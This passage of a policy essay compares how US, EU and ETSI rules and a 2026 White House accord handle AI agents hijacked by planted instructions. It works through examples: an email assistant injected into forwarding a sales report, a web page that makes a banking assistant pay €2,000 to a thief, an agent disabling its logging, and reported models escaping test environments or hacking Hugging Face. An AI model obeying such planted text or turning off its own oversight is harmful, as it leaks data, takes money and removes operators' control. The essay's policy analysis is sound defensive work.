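NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide, separates robustness from security in nearly the same way as Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It lists robustness, defined as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, under "valid and reliable". It lists attacks, including adversarial examples and data poisoning, under "secure and resilient". The framework's categories overlap somewhat, because it describes resilience as related to robustness and extending to adversarial use. NIST's 2024 companion guide for generative AI puts direct and indirect prompt injection under information security.

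In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing agents. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* describes several kinds of risk in the request. In one, an uncompromised model receives hostile data, such as an indirect prompt injection. In another, someone has already compromised the model, for example by poisoning its training data. CAISI also included agents that cause harm without any hostile input, so its idea of agent security was wider than Article 15's idea of cybersecurity.

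The US government took a narrower approach in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives voluntary advice on incidents in which agents don't act as their operators intended or authorised. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

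An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, and the agencies do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Forwarding the sales report could therefore be a control incident if the assistant did it on its own initiative, but not if a stranger told it to.

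This is an odd use of "instructed", since the stranger had no right to instruct the assistant. The distinction is still useful because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted may have a fault in its goals or training, and investigators would want to know whether it will do so again without an attacker. The definition is harder to apply when one incident involves both kinds of action. If a planted email tells an agent to copy a file, and the agent also turns off its logging without being told to, only the copying is instructed.

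Another footnote contrasts control incidents, where an AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. The forwarded sales report easily fits the second definition, because someone without lawful authority compromised confidential information.

The recommended precautions depend much less on the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop them quickly. These three measures would also limit the harm a stranger's email could cause. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft attack taxonomy focused on agents, which it wants other standards to draw on.

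### ETSI's single duty

The European standards body ETSI treats attacks and accidents together. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires companies to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The same requirement covers the planted email, the manager's unusual request for "the gist", and a model that breaks down.

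The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, but the provision on threat modelling omits it from its examples, which are data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data. Although the examples are not a complete list, an auditor who used them as a checklist could approve an email assistant that nobody had tested with a hostile email.

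The standard is more useful on who should do what. It calls those who create or adapt a model or system "developers", and those who deploy or maintain one "system operators". One company can be both. Four of its requirements bear directly on hijacked agents:

- **Permissions:** developers and operators must give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risks of granting them.
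- **Unresolved threats:** developers must tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass this on to users.
- **Testing:** developers must put what they release through a security assessment, and operators must test a system before deploying it.
- **Logs:** operators must record system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents.

Under the permissions requirement, the manager's assistant would not have had a tool for sending mail if its only job was to summarise it. The requirement on unresolved threats suits a weakness that David C of the NCSC thinks developers can reduce but not remove.

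ETSI notes that the developers described in its standard can be "providers" under the AI Act, and the operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. Article 15 covers how a system is designed and developed, so it is mainly the provider's responsibility. Deployers of high-risk systems have other duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. A deployer that connects an agent to an account it doesn't need may not break any specific rule in Article 15, but it would fall short of the ETSI standard.

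The standard isn't legally binding by itself, but it can still matter if customers write it into contracts or governments adopt it. Wired-Gov reports that the UK plans to align its code of practice on AI security with the standard.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

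The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This wording followed incidents in which models broke out of test environments, so it mostly concerns attacks by models rather than attacks on them.

A hijacked agent might still be covered by it. If a planted web page made an agent break into a supplier's database, the agent would have accessed a system in an unintended way, regardless of who prompted it. The sales report example fits poorly, because the assistant used a mailbox and a send tool that the vendor had deliberately given it.

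According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The published commitments do not require these standards to cover planted instructions, nor do they set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

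The accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also leaves out most of the companies that deploy agents. Even an excellent standard for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would not stop a small vendor from giving its email assistant too many tools.

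### A separate duty or a single one

These laws and standards leave legislators free to write a duty specifically about untrusted text that causes an agent to act, or to rely on a general duty to make AI systems resilient.

A separate duty to test agents against planted instructions could require results for text from third parties, in the kinds of source the agent will read, with attackers who adapt to the defences. Under a general duty, a company could choose the test on which its product did best, even though a model's resistance to jailbreaks or direct injections is a poor guide to its resistance to planted instructions.

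It could also apply directly to the deployer, who often decides which accounts and tools the agent can use. Putting pressure on the model's developer won't remove an unnecessary payment tool from the deployer's product.

The drawback is that someone has to define the category, and legal arguments over the definition do nothing for the customer. If the duty covers only instructions from people with no authority over the agent, an attacker can avoid it by planting a false fact instead, such as the weather forecast that leads an agent to cancel a garden party or a fraudster's account number on an invoice. Companies might also argue over intent, since the release notes that made a chatbot act like a gerbil looked like an injection but had no hostile author.

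A single duty avoids most of these gaps. It also keeps pressure on the model's developer, who might otherwise blame every hijacking on the permissions the deployer granted. A developer can make a model much harder to hijack, as Anthropic did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and no deployer could have made that change.

The two approaches can be combined. A law can impose one broad duty of resilience and still require separate test results for jailbreaks, planted instructions and ordinary variation in input. It can also require the deployer to limit the agent's permissions, whatever might cause the agent to go wrong. This combination handles the false invoice better than a law about injections would, and it prevents a good average score from hiding poor results for the mailbox. ETSI's standard comes close, but it doesn't require separate test results.

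### When a web page makes an agent send money

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant from a vendor and offers it to customers, and the assistant runs on another company's model. A customer asks the assistant to find a plumber online and pay a €200 deposit. One of the web pages the assistant reads contains a planted instruction, and the assistant sends €2,000 to the page's author.

The author is the thief and owes the money back, but the customer may never find out who that is. The other parties each had some chance to prevent the loss:

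| Party | What it could have done | Most relevant duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Under ETSI, warn operators of threats it can't resolve |
| Vendor | Make the harness check the payee and the amount | Under ETSI, limit permissions and test the assistant |
| Bank | Cap payments and hold those to new payees | Under ETSI, limit permissions, test, log actions and warn customers |
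| Customer | Read any request to confirm the payment | None in these texts |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act probably would not apply, because paying a plumber is not a high-risk use. Article 55 would apply to the developer if its model were large enough, but a single theft is not a systemic risk.

The customer would first ask the bank for a refund. Under EU payment rules, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and this customer authorised €200 to a plumber, not €2,000 to a stranger. The bank could reply that the customer had authorised the assistant to make payments. The EU's current payment directive dates from 2015, long before banks offered such assistants, and doesn't directly address that argument. The bank would have a much stronger case if the customer had approved a screen showing the wrong payee and amount.

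The bank might then try to recover the money from the vendor or developer, but its success would depend largely on its contracts with them. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss.

American law is no clearer. Duball writes that developer and deployer liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and that state laws have focused on chatbots and automated decisions. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market listing prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Plaintiffs suing over an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. But those models acted without an outside attacker, and a court might be more lenient towards a developer whose model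 had been deceived by one.

Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, argues that AI companies should themselves propose a realistic framework of legal accountability for what agents do in cyberspace. A reasonable starting point would be to put most of the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In this case that is the bank, which could have held any payment above the requested €200 without knowing anything about language models. The developer should bear more of the loss if it knew that a new version of its model was easier to hijack and did not disclose this.

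### What the incident reports would record

Some reporting schemes are based only on the harm an incident involves, whatever its cause. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report one within 15 days, whether a planted text or the system's own error caused it. The theft of €2,000 through a low-risk assistant would almost certainly not qualify.

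California's 2025 law on frontier models also sets a high threshold, because its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. European data protection law sets a lower threshold. If the forwarded sales report contained personal data about customers, the manager's employer would generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notification would describe the leaked data and the likely consequences, but might not mention that an AI agent had sent the report.

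NIST, NSA and CISA do use the cause, so the same leak can go into different records:

| What happened | Article 15, if the system were high-risk | US key practices |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send the report | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity incident |
| The assistant sends the report to an outsider by mistake | Robustness | Control incident, if significant and against the operator's limits |
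| A user jailbreaks the assistant into sending the report | Cybersecurity, though the user is not a third party | Instructed, so not primarily a control incident |

A company may not know which row applies when it discovers the leak. It would have to find the text that led the agent to send the email, and the attacker may have deleted the web page or planted the instruction in the agent's memory weeks earlier. If the company could report the unauthorised action first and add the cause later, it would not have to guess.

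The bank would probably record the plumber payment as ordinary payment fraud. A regulator who wanted to know how often agents cause such losses would need the bank to record that an agent made the payment, which model the agent ran on, who wrote the text that prompted the payment and what the harness checked. ETSI's logging requirement would preserve some of this information, but it doesn't require anyone to send it to a regulator.

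Failed attacks are even less likely to be reported. The October guidance defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident, which excludes a planted instruction that the harness blocked at the last moment. The agencies' definition of a cybersecurity incident includes imminent threats, so a company could record the blocked attack under that definition. It would also have good reason to warn other companies, since their agents may encounter the same web page.
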